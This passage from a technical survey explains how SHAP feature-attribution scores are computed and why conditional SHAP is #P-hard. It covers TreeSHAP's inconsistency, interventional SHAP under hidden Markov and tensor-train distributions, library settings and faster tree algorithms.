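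Defining the value of the full coalition as F(x) would correct the total, but other coalitions could still have the arbitrary value 0. It seems better to add x to the dataset as an extra row. Every coalition then has a matching row, the scores add up correctly, and adding a constant to the output doesn't change them. Computing the scores is still #P-hard.

### What sparse matches do to the scores

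Even with x in the dataset, exact matches run out quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 rows and 30 binary features that behave like independent coin tosses. Each known feature roughly halves the number of other rows that match x, so after ten features only about one other row still matches. Features revealed after that usually change v(S) very little, however much the model depends on them.

In the extreme case, no other row shares any of x's values, as is typical of continuous measurements. Revealing any feature then leaves only x, so the first feature revealed receives the entire difference F(x) − E[F]. Every feature is equally likely to come first, so all of them get the same score, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that this makes the scores extremely sensitive to noise. Adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would give identical scores to all ten variables,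 including sex and body mass index.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports the same problem in a simulation with independent, normally distributed features. A feature that the model ignores received as much credit in the empirical scores as the two it uses. Because the features are independent, that feature's correct score under the true distribution is zero. A score computed exactly from the dataset can therefore be a poor estimate of the score under the distribution that produced the data.

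### What practitioners estimate instead

One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi count a row as matching if it lies within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of x on each known feature. They found no clear way to choose this tolerance, even though changing it changed the scores. The method in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) also classifies each row as similar or not similar to x on each feature, then averages the model's output over the rows that are similar on all the known features. It uses only observed rows, so it never runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic.

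Using near matches makes the averages more stable but doesn't make exact scores easier to compute. It turns the dataset into a table of 0s and 1s, where a 1 means the row is close to x on that feature. Any table from the hardness proof can arise this way, so the problem remains #P-hard.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use gradual weights instead of a cutoff. They started from Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general approximation method, which draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. For each coalition S, they measure the distance D between x and every row on the features in S, adjusted for the features' variances and correlations. The row then gets the weight

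exp(−D² / (2σ²))

and v(S) is the weighted average of the model's output when the known features come from x and the unknown ones from the row. A small σ relies on a few close rows, which keeps the bias low but makes the estimate noisy. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns back into Kernel SHAP.

Aas and colleagues also tried fitting a multivariate normal distribution, which has formulas for its conditional distributions. In a test with three equally correlated normal features and a linear model, all the new methods beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten features, the weighted rows worked well for small coalitions, but the fitted distributions did better when many features were known. They therefore suggest using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for larger ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value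 feature attributions* (2022) also warns that estimates based on similar rows can be inaccurate when many features are known.

Another approach estimates v(S) by regression, training a model with squared-error loss to predict F(x) from the features in S alone. The model is useful only if it smooths over the data, because the function with the smallest squared error on the training rows is the average over exact matches, which is the empirical v(S) again. *Threading the Needle* proves that a regression model of this kind converges to the empirical values, and in its simulation more data did not correct the scores.

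*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends a parametric distribution if we can specify it almost correctly. Otherwise it recommends either a generative model of the features or a regression model similar in form to the model we are explaining.

Training a separate regression model for every coalition is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets and can make predictions for a new table without further training. They compared methods by the average squared difference between the prediction and the estimated v(S). On a dataset of abalone measurements with eight features, most of them strongly correlated, the error was 9.14 for the method that assumes independence and 1.14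 for the best version of TabPFN. The best earlier method had an error of 1.18 and took about 12 hours. TabPFN took four minutes, but it ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method did not.

TabPFN did slightly worse than tree-based regression when the model being explained was also tree-based. All these methods estimate v(S) one coalition at a time, and Olsen and Christensen estimated it for every coalition, so they used datasets with at most 14 features. The largest dataset had 16,384 coalitions, and explaining 162 predictions took TabPFN up to three days.

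## TreeSHAP and the distribution it uses

TreeSHAP is the standard algorithm for explaining decision trees and sums of trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced it as a way to compute exact conditional SHAP scores in polynomial time. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a model of 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features. The user doesn't have to supply a feature distribution, because TreeSHAP uses the training counts, the number of training rows that reached each node. If the features are dependent, however, its scores are generally not conditional SHAP scores.

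### The recursion

To find v(S) for an input x, TreeSHAP starts at the root of the tree and applies two rules at each node:

- If the node tests a feature in S, follow the branch that x takes.
- If it tests any other feature, go down both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training rows.

At a leaf, the recursion returns the leaf's value.

Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a tree that predicts disease risk by testing for fever and then for cough. The output is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and a quarter of the training rows fall in each of the four leaves. For a patient with both symptoms, v(∅) is 20. If we know only the fever, the recursion follows the fever branch and averages 0 and 80 to get 40. If we know only the cough, it averages 80 from the fever branch and 0 from the other, which is also 40. Each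 symptom therefore has a Shapley value of 30.

Running the recursion separately for every coalition would take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and records, for each coalition size, the proportion of coalitions that reach each leaf. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth.

This works because each leaf's contribution to v(S) is a product with one factor per known feature. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write it as

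r · Π over i in S of q_i

Here r is the leaf's value times the training shares of all the branches on its path. The factor q_i is 1 if the path never tests feature i, 0 if x fails a test of feature i on the path, and otherwise 1 divided by the product of the shares of the branches that test feature i. For the leaf with value 80, r = 80 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 20 and q_i is 2 for each symptom, so knowing one symptom gives 40 and knowing both gives 80. We can add up these products for each coalition size with a short polynomial, as we did with the odds of disease under naive Bayes.

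*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) concluded that computing exact Shapley values for trees is not NP-hard. This is true if v(S) is defined as the recursion's output, but the paper also calls that output a conditional expectation.

### The counterexample

Users pointed out the discrepancy on GitHub, and Van den Broeck and colleagues published a small example. Its dataset has two binary features, X1 and X2, and the rows (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) occur 2, 1, 1 and 2 times. The tree tests X1 at the root and X2 below it.

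Suppose we know only that X2 = 0. Three rows match, two of them (0,0) and one (1,0), so the conditional expectation is 2/3 · F(0,0) + 1/3 · F(1,0). The recursion starts at the root, which splits on X1. X1 is unknown and three of the six rows go each way, so both branches get weight 1/2. The recursion then follows X2 = 0 in each branch and returns 1/2 · F(0,0) + 1/2 · F(1,0).

The error is in the weights used to average at the root. They should be the probabilities of X1 given X2 = 0, but the training counts give the probabilities of X1 among all rows. The recursion uses the known value of X2 only to choose a leaf, and does not then correct the weights at the root. Van den Broeck and colleagues describe this as a missing normalization. The two leaves with X2 = 0 hold 2/6 and 1/6 of the rows, and dividing these shares by their total of 1/2 would give the correct weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

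The error did not show up in the fever example because the symptoms were independent there. To see how it affects the scores, let F be 1 for the input (0,0) and 0 otherwise, and explain (0,0). A tree for F can test either feature first:

| | Conditional | TreeSHAP, X1 at the root | TreeSHAP, X2 at the root | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| v({X1}) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
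| v({X2}) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| v({X1, X2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP(X1) | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| SHAP(X2) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

The two trees compute the same function and come from the same data, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and attribute the method's popularity to its speed.

In this example, the recursion gives the conditional value when the root's feature is known and the interventional value when the feature below it is known. So TreeSHAP does not apply either definition consistently to one distribution. When no feature is known, it weights the four leaves by their shares of the six rows, so the distribution could only be that of the dataset. But neither definition, applied to the dataset, gives all of the recursion's values. Even so, Sarpong and Commey described this version of TreeSHAP in July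 2026 as an empirical conditional expectation along the tree's splits.

### Why a fast repair is unlikely

The tree and its training counts may not contain enough information to compute conditional SHAP. For the earlier three-row dataset, (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the model F = X0, the tree has a single split, with one row on one side and two on the other. TreeSHAP gives X0 a score of 2/3 for the input (1,1,1), but the conditional score is 7/18. If the rows were (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,1,1), the tree and its counts would be the same, but the conditional score would be 2/3. An algorithm that uses only the tree and its counts therefore can't compute the correct conditional score for both datasets.

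Suppose the tree describes the whole distribution, with every path to a non-empty leaf testing every feature. For one coalition, we can restore the missing normalization by dividing by the total share of the leaves that agree with the known values. This total is a sum over leaves that changes from one coalition to the next, so a leaf's contribution no longer splits into one factor per feature, and TreeSHAP's shortcut fails.

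Van den Broeck and colleagues show that any other shortcut would have to solve a #P-hard problem. They encode a dataset as a tree that tests the features in a fixed order. A branch that matches no row ends immediately in a leaf with probability 0, and one that matches a complete row ends in a leaf with that row's probability. The three-row dataset becomes a tree with seven leaves. In general, the tree is at most about twice the size of the table.

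A polynomial-time algorithm that computes exact conditional scores under distributions given by trees would therefore also compute them under every empirical distribution, and that problem is #P-hard even for F = X0.

### One background row at a time

The interventional version of TreeSHAP uses a background dataset instead of the training counts. It computes baseline SHAP scores with each background row as the reference and averages them, which gives exact interventional SHAP scores for that dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof that the algorithm is correct.

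For a given leaf, let A be the set of features with a test on the path that x passes and z fails, and B the set with a test that z passes and x fails. If both inputs fail some test, or if a feature belongs to both sets, no mixture of x and z can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing. Otherwise, a mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes every feature in A from x and every feature in B from z. With a features in A, b features in B and a leaf value of ℓ, the leaf adds

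- ℓ · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! to the score of each feature in A
- −ℓ · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! to the score of each feature in B

In the six-row example, only the leaf for (0,0) has a non-zero value. If the background row is (1,1), both features must come from x to reach it, so each gets 1/2. If the row is (1,0), X1 gets 1, and if it is (0,1), X2 gets 1. The row (0,0) has the same output as x and adds nothing. The six rows include two copies of (1,1) and one of (1,0), so the average for X1 is (2 · 1/2 + 1)/6 = 1/3, as in the table.

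For each background row, the most efficient implementation takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. It is fast because every row has the same weight, 1/m, whichever features are known, whereas under conditional SHAP the weights change with the set of known features.

Laberge and Pequignot explain that the scores for one background row can be used to answer a contrastive question, such as why the model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. The averaged scores compare x with the whole background group, so choosing a different group can change them. The scores don't depend on how the tree is arranged, because the calculation uses only the model's outputs. Marzouk and colleagues extend this version from datasets to hidden Markov models.

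### What the SHAP library computes

The documentation of the SHAP library calls its tree method "fast and exact" under several possible assumptions about feature dependence. Users choose between these settings:

| Setting | Background data | What the library does |
|---|---|---|
| "tree_path_dependent" | Not required | Uses the training counts stored in the model |
| "interventional" | Required | Averages over the background rows |
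| "auto" (the default) | Optional | Uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data, and the path-dependent one otherwise |

Under the default, adding a background dataset therefore changes both the definition of the scores and the data used to compute them. In the six-row example with X1 at the root, the scores are 5/12 and 1/4 without background data, and 1/3 each with the six rows as background. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47.0 reworked this option in March 2025.

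The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows because the running time grows in proportion to their number. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a log message that appears when the library uses only a sample of the background data. The library can explain a model's probability output or loss only with the interventional method. For an XGBoost classifier, it explains the log-odds by default.

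### Faster algorithms for the same scores

Most of the newer exact algorithms for path-dependent scores compute the same v(S) as the original recursion, only faster. Wettenstein and colleagues compare their computational complexity per explained prediction. In the table, T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, N the number of nodes, D the depth, and d the largest number of different features on any path.

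| Algorithm | Time proportional to | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | T · L · D² | Slow for deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 and Woodelf | T · L · D | Preprocessing time grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | T · N · D | Numerically unstable |
| TreeGrad-Shap | T · N · d/2 | Time still grows with d |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | T · N | Uses a fixed number of points, so it may be inexact for long paths |

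*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced Woodelf, which represents paths through a decision tree as logical formulas. Woodelf can also compute Banzhaf values and scores for interactions between features.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP replaces the sum over coalition sizes with an integral. Suppose every feature other than X1 is independently known with probability p. The expected change when X1 becomes known is then a polynomial in p, and averaging it over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley score. For the six-row example with X1 at the root, the polynomial is 1/3 + p/6, and its average is 5/12.

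Gauss-Legendre quadrature computes such averages exactly from the polynomial's values at a few points. Here the single point p = 1/2 is enough. In general, it needs half as many points as there are different features on the longest path, a bound that *QuadraSHAP* also gives. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which is exact, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 16 different features. In their experiments, the error on longer paths was also below the rounding error of the output format.

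On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. By May 2026, XGBoost had merged it for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent scores, so it will use the new method too. Another explanation library, shapiq, uses the method in its default, path-dependent mode. It requires a reference dataset for interventional scores.

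Exact tree algorithms can also help explain models that aren't trees. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) evaluate v(S) for a sample of coalitions and train a tree ensemble to predict it from which features are in S. They compute the ensemble's Shapley values exactly, then use sampled coalitions to correct for its prediction errors. In their experiments, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator. The method works with any definition of v(S), including the conditional one, because the trees take the coalition as input instead of the feature values, but the scores are estimates.

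## Hidden Markov and tensor-train distributions

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates features from a Markov chain of unobserved states. At each step, the current state emits one feature value and the chain moves to its next state. For example, a patient's illness might switch between mild and severe while we see only the daily temperature readings. The readings usually don't form a Markov chain themselves, because every earlier reading carries some information about the current state.

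Conditional SHAP scores are #P-hard to compute under HMMs, even for a model that just returns the value of a single feature. However, Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional and baseline SHAP scores can be computed under HMMs in polynomial time for weighted automata, decision trees, sums of trees and linear regression.

### HMMs over a fixed set of features

An ordinary HMM can generate sequences of any length. For data with n features, Marzouk and colleagues define a version that stops after n steps. To specify one, we give an order of the features, the starting probabilities of the hidden states, and a transition matrix and an emission matrix for each position. The probability of an input x is then

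P(x) = αᵀ · D_1(x_1) · T_1 · D_2(x_2) · T_2 · … · D_n(x_n) · 1

Here α holds the starting probabilities, T_i is a transition matrix, and D_i(v) is a diagonal matrix with each state's probability of emitting v at position i. The final 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying the matrices adds up the probabilities of all the paths the hidden chain could have taken.

In the earlier disease example, suppose the disease is hidden and only the three tests are features. Half of all patients are sick. The tests are positive for 80, 90 and 50 percent of sick patients and for 40, 30 and 10 percent of healthy ones. The hidden state never changes, so there are only two paths, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. The probability that the first two tests are positive is 1/2 · 0.8 · 0.9 + 1/2 · 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.42.

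HMMs include all the main distributions from the earlier sections:

| Distribution | Hidden states | What the HMM does |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One | Emits each feature with its own probabilities |
| Markov chain | One per feature value | Moves as the chain does and emits the current state |
| Naive Bayes | One per value of the parent | Keeps the same state throughout, emits it as the first feature, then emits the others |
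| Dataset | One per row and position | Picks a row at random and emits its values in order |

For a dataset with m rows and n features, the last construction needs m · n states, or only m if the emission matrices differ between positions. Marzouk and colleagues save some states by letting rows share states for as long as their values match from the start. The three-row dataset (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) then needs eight states, one for each distinct prefix: 0, 1, 00, 01, 11, 001, 010 and 111. The chain starts in state 0 with probability 2/3, moves from there to 01 with probability 1/2, and then always moves to 010, so the row (0,1,0) has probability 1/3.

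The reverse inclusion does not hold, because an HMM with one hidden state can spread its probability over 2^100 inputs, and a dataset would need a separate row for each.

The order of the features affects the size of the HMM. Suppose 15 features are independent coin tosses and 15 others copy them. If all the copies come after all the originals, the hidden state in the middle has to record 15 tosses, which takes 2^15 = 32,768 states. If each copy comes directly after its original, two states are enough.

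### Why conditional SHAP is hard under HMMs

An HMM can represent the empirical distribution of any dataset, so an algorithm for conditional SHAP under HMMs would also compute conditional SHAP scores on datasets. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing these scores on datasets is #P-hard for F = X0, so conditional SHAP is #P-hard under HMMs too. The probabilities in an HMM built from a dataset are all ratios of row counts, so this argument doesn't need the enormous likelihood ratios used in the naive Bayes proof.

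The algorithm for Markov chains fails for HMMs because it writes P(p), the probability of a pattern p, as a product. In an HMM, P(p) is a sum over hidden paths. For the pattern 11# in the disease example, the sum is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, and we can't get 1/0.42 by inverting each path's probability and adding the results.

We also can't write P(p) as a product in which each factor depends only on the last known feature. The third test is positive with probability 0.40 if we know only that the second is positive, but 0.44 if we know that the first is positive as well. An automaton that computes 1/P(p) would have to track the posterior probability of disease. The number of states it needs can grow exponentially with the number of tests, by the rank argument from the section on Markov chains.

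Now let the model be F = X1 AND X2, so that it ignores the third test, and let the input be (1,1,1).

| Known tests | P(known tests positive) | P(known tests, X1 and X2 positive) | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X3 | 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| X1, X2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
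| X1, X3 | 0.22 | 0.186 | 0.845 | 0.6 |
| X2, X3 | 0.24 | 0.186 | 0.775 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.186 | 0.186 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores are about 0.256, 0.221 and 0.103, and the interventional scores are 0.29, 0.29 and 0. Each set adds up to 0.58, the prediction minus the average prediction.

Each conditional value is the third column divided by the second. Small automata can compute both columns, so any single value is easy to find, but the divisor changes with the coalition. The interventional values need no divisor because the unknown tests follow the same distribution whichever tests are known.

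### Computing interventional scores

Marzouk and colleagues write interventional SHAP in terms of an operation called "do". It takes a pattern p, a random sequence z and the input w, and returns a sequence with w's values in the known positions and z's values in the unknown ones. With p = 1#1#, z = 0100 and w = 1011, the result is 1110. The value of a coalition is then

v(p) = Σ over z of P(z) · F(do(p, z, w))

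To compute this, they use multi-alphabet automata, which read several sequences in parallel and have one matrix for each combination of symbols. The central one reads p, z and a third sequence u. It outputs 1 if u = do(p, z, w) and 0 otherwise. Each position can be checked separately, so the state only has to record the position. Three projections, each of which multiplies two machines and sums over one sequence, then produce the score:

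1. Multiply by F(u) and sum over u. Only u = do(p, z, w) contributes, which leaves F(do(p, z, w)).
2. Multiply by P(z) and sum over z. This leaves v(p).
3. Take the difference between v(p) with feature i known and with feature i unknown, multiply it by the Shapley weight of p, and sum over p.

For conditional SHAP, the second step would have to use P(z)/P(p) for the sequences z that match p. Comparing the matrices shows why the interventional version avoids this division. Let A_i(v) be the HMM's matrix for value v at position i, and B_i(v) the model's matrix. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B is a larger matrix that tracks the states of both machines at once. After the first two projections, each position contributes one of two matrices:

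- U_i = Σ over v of A_i(v) ⊗ B_i(v), if the feature is unknown
- K_i = (Σ over v of A_i(v)) ⊗ B_i(w_i), if it is known

If the feature is unknown, the model reads whatever value the HMM emits. If it is known, the model reads the input's value and the HMM may emit any value, so the total probability stays at 1. Conditional SHAP would use A_i(w_i) ⊗ B_i(w_i) for a known feature. This drops the probability of all other values, so conditional SHAP must divide by P(p) to restore the total to 1.

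We can also add up v(S) over all coalitions of each size by multiplying the matrices U_i + t · K_i, for a variable t. Multiplying the result by the start and end vectors gives a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the totals. In the example, the polynomial is 0.42 + 1.62t + 2.2t² + t³, and 1.62 is the sum of the interventional values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.42.

For 100 binary features, five hidden states and a ten-state model, this takes about 50 million multiplications. Scoring one feature requires two such runs over the other features, one with that feature known and one with it unknown. The original construction is slower because its automaton for the Shapley weights alone has on the order of n³ states. Marzouk and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the construction.

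Baseline SHAP needs no separate algorithm. We replace the HMM with one that always emits the reference input.

Alternatively, we can draw sequences from the HMM and use them as a background dataset for interventional TreeSHAP. Each sequence gives one sample of the score, so we can use the earlier Hoeffding bound to choose how many to draw.

### Trees, linear regression and global scores

The result extends to decision trees and sums of trees through the earlier conversions into weighted automata. For linear regression, the construction in the paper's appendix multiplies the feature weights along a single path when it should add them. This doesn't affect the theorem, because we can instead use the two-state automaton that counted 1s in the section on Markov chains, replacing the top-right entry of each matrix with the weight for that feature and value.

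The HMM also makes little difference for linear regression. A feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, so dependence between features doesn't affect it. For a tree, the scores depend on the joint distribution of the features along each path, so an HMM can give different scores from a product distribution with the same means.

The theorem also covers global scores, which Marzouk and colleagues define as the average of a feature's score over inputs drawn from the distribution. Positive and negative scores cancel in this average. Swapping the input and the reference changes the sign of every baseline SHAP score. Interventional SHAP averages baseline scores over references, so the global interventional score averages them over pairs of inputs and references drawn from the same distribution. Each pair is as likely as its reverse, so the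 global score is zero for every feature of every model.

By the same symmetry, the global baseline score for a reference r is the interventional score of r with its sign reversed. The global conditional score is also always zero, since averaging v(S) over all inputs gives E[F] for every coalition. According to the appendix, this score is #P-hard to compute under HMMs, which can't be right if it is always zero. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would give a more useful measure, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

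### Models that remain hard to explain

Exact scores are hard to compute for voting trees and neural networks, even with baseline SHAP. For voting trees, Marzouk and colleagues encode a CNF formula as a vote among trees, as in the earlier proof for independent features. They also add a feature Y, and each clause's tree votes 1 only if Y = 1 as well. The input is all 1s and the reference is all 0s, so each coalition of variables corresponds to the assignment in which exactly those variables are true.

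Revealing Y changes the output from 0 to 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise changes nothing. The score of Y is therefore the total Shapley weight of the satisfying assignments. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or b), these are {b} and {a, b}, so the score is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The score is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard.

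The hardness proof for neural networks uses weighted voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A dummy is a player whose votes never change the outcome. With votes of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, the third player is a dummy. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete in general. A recurrent network with ReLU activations can add up the votes and compare them with the quota, so a feature's baseline score is positive exactly when the corresponding player is not a dummy. A steep sigmoid unit approximates the same game closely enough for a small threshold to separate dummies from other players.

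These results carry over to interventional SHAP on datasets and under HMMs, since interventional SHAP with a one-row dataset is baseline SHAP.

| Distribution and variant | Trees, sums of trees, linear regression, weighted automata | Trees that vote | Sigmoid networks | Recurrent ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial | NP-hard | Hard unless P = NP | coNP-hard |
| Independent features, conditional or interventional | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
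| Markov chain, conditional | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Dataset, interventional | Polynomial | NP-hard | Hard unless P = NP | coNP-hard |
| Dataset, conditional | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| HMM, interventional | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| HMM, conditional | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Several of these labels are stronger than the ones that Marzouk and colleagues give in their own summary table:

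- For conditional SHAP on datasets, they list trees and weighted automata as NP-hard instead of #P-hard, as noted earlier. The original #P-hardness theorem applies to all four columns, because each of these model classes contains functions of a single feature.
- For conditional SHAP under HMMs, they list trees and weighted automata as #P-hard, which is correct. However, they derive it from the naive Bayes theorem, which claims only NP-hardness. The theorem on datasets is a better basis for the label.
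- For sigmoid networks with independent features, they list NP-hard, but Van den Broeck and colleagues had already shown #P-hardness.
- For recurrent networks with independent features, they also list NP-hard. Their voting-game network gives a stronger result. If every feature is a fair coin toss, the network's average output gives the number of coalitions that reach the quota. Subtracting the number that reach a quota one vote higher leaves those with exactly the quota, and counting these is #P-hard.

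Their argument for voting trees on datasets also relies on converting a naive Bayes distribution into a dataset of polynomial size. This is impossible in general, because the distribution can give positive probability to exponentially many inputs. The label is still correct, since a single tree is already an ensemble.

### Tensor trains

A tensor is an array with any number of indices, so a vector has one index and a matrix has two. The full table of probabilities for n features is a tensor with n indices. A tensor train represents such a table compactly by writing each entry as a product of matrices, one per feature:

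P(x_1, …, x_n) = G_1(x_1) · G_2(x_2) · … · G_n(x_n)

A tensor train gives the probability of an input as a product of matrices, one per feature, each selected by that feature's value. The first matrix is a row and the last is a column, so the product is a single number. A tensor train is therefore a weighted automaton for sequences of a fixed length, with separate matrices for each position. HMMs also have this form, but their matrices contain only probabilities, while those of a tensor train can have negative entries as long as the products are valid probabilities.

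Tensor trains therefore also include many Born machines, a type of distribution that comes from quantum physics. A Born machine computes a number for each input, often with a tensor train, and makes the input's probability proportional to the square of that number. Suppose the number is the count of 1s minus the count of 0s. With four binary features, the squares for all 16 inputs add up to 64. The input 1111 has probability 16/64 = 1/4, each input with three 1s has probability 1/16, and inputs with two 1s have probability zero. 3 × 3 matrices are enough for any number of features, because we only need to track the difference, its square and a constant.

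An HMM for this distribution needs more hidden states as the number of features grows. With 200 features, the set of hidden states the chain could be in after the first 100 determines which second halves are possible. A second half with a difference of −10 is impossible after a first half with a difference of 10, because the two cancel, but possible after one with a difference of 20. Differences of 10 and 20 must therefore lead to different sets of hidden states. The same is true of any two of the 101 possible differences, so the HMM needs 101 different sets. Six hidden states have only 64 subsets, so it needs at least seven states.

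In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP (which they call marginal SHAP) takes polynomial time to compute if the model and the distribution are both tensor trains. The computation uses only sums and products, so it also works with negative entries. At each position, it combines a block from the model, one from the distribution and one for the coalition weights. A fourth block passes either the input's value or the randomly drawn value to the model, as the "do" operation does.

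The combined blocks form another tensor train, which represents the scores of every feature for every possible input. Writing out these scores for 100 binary features would take 100 · 2^100 numbers, but the tensor train has polynomial size. We get the scores for one input by selecting the matrices for that input and multiplying them. Conditional SHAP remains #P-hard because tensor trains include HMMs.

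### Parallel computation

These scores can also be computed quickly in parallel. The class NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

To multiply 100 matrices, the processors first multiply neighbouring pairs, which leaves 50 matrices, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. This takes seven rounds instead of 99 successive multiplications. Within each round, the processors compute all the products of entries at once and add them in pairs, which takes a logarithmic number of steps. The total time is therefore proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size, so Marzouk and colleagues place the problem in the subclass NC².

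The result extends to decision trees, sums of trees, linear regression and linear recurrent networks, under any tensor-train distribution. A tree with L leaves becomes a tensor train with L × L diagonal matrices. Each diagonal entry corresponds to one path and is 1 if the feature's value is consistent with that path. The proof assumes that the tree is already stored as a list of paths. Converting it to this form takes polynomial time and only has to be done once.

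This result is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. In its analysis, the number of processors grows with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is 10^10, before multiplying by the sizes of the model's and the distribution's matrices. A real machine would have far fewer processors, so its speed-up would be much smaller.

### Unrestricted tensor networks

In a general tensor network, the blocks can be connected in any pattern, and we sum over every index that two blocks share. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is #P-hard for such networks, even if the features are independent coin tosses.

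Each clause of a CNF formula becomes a small automaton that records whether the input has satisfied the clause so far. The automata form the rows of a grid, with one column per feature. Copy tensors, whose entries are 1 if all their indices are equal and 0 otherwise, give every row the same feature values. The grid has polynomial size and computes the formula, so its average output gives the number of solutions. We could merge the grid's rows into a single tensor train, but each clause would double the number of rows in its matrices, to about a billion for 30 clauses.

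The distribution alone can make the problem hard. Let X1 to Xn be fair coin tosses, and let X0 be 1 exactly when they satisfy a given Boolean formula. For the model F = X0 and an input with X0 = 1, the interventional score of X0 is 1 minus the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this score is therefore as hard as counting the formula's solutions, even though the model just returns one feature. For the same model, the score of X0 is easy to compute if the features instead follow a hidden Markov model (HMM) or a tensor-train distribution.

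### Narrow neural networks

Marzouk and colleagues also use tensor trains to find binarized neural networks with tractable scores. In these networks, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. Limiting the depth doesn't make the scores tractable, because one hidden layer can already encode a CNF formula with three literals per clause. Each hidden neuron adds up the three literals of one clause, counting +1 for true and −1 for false, plus a bias of 2. The total is negative only if all three literals are false. The output neuron checks that every clause is satisfied.

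Limiting the network's width does help. A neuron in the first layer outputs +1 if at least R of its inputs have the required sign, so an automaton can simulate it by counting up to R. Simulating W neurons at once takes about (R + 1)^W states. After the last feature, the automaton's state determines the output of the whole first layer, and a lookup table with 2^W entries maps that to the network's output, however many layers follow.

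For a fixed width, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent can grow with the width because R can be as large as the number of inputs. If R is also fixed, the exponent does not depend on the width. With R = 10, three neurons require 1,331 states and ten require about 26 billion, so the method is practical only for very narrow networks.

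## Limiting the feature orderings by a causal graph

Interventional SHAP avoids some of the hardness of conditional SHAP by redefining v(S). Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional v(S) but leave out some feature orderings. Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed them in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) to bring causal knowledge into explanations.

The user supplies a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. An ordering is allowed if every cause comes before its effects. The asymmetric value of feature i is the average amount it adds over the allowed orderings:

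ASV(i) = (1/number of allowed orderings) · Σ over allowed orderings of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

As before, S contains the features ahead of i. Asymmetric values still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player condition, but not symmetry.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, give a small example from cancer prediction. The features are a patient's genes (G), the state of the disease (D) and a confounder such as age (C), and the genes affect the disease state. Three of the six orderings are allowed: GDC, GCD and CGD. D comes after G alone in one of them and after both G and C in two, so the coalition {G} has weight 1/3 for D and {G, C} has weight 2/3. Ordinary SHAP would also count what D adds to the empty coalition and to {C}.

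### Naive Bayes with the parent first

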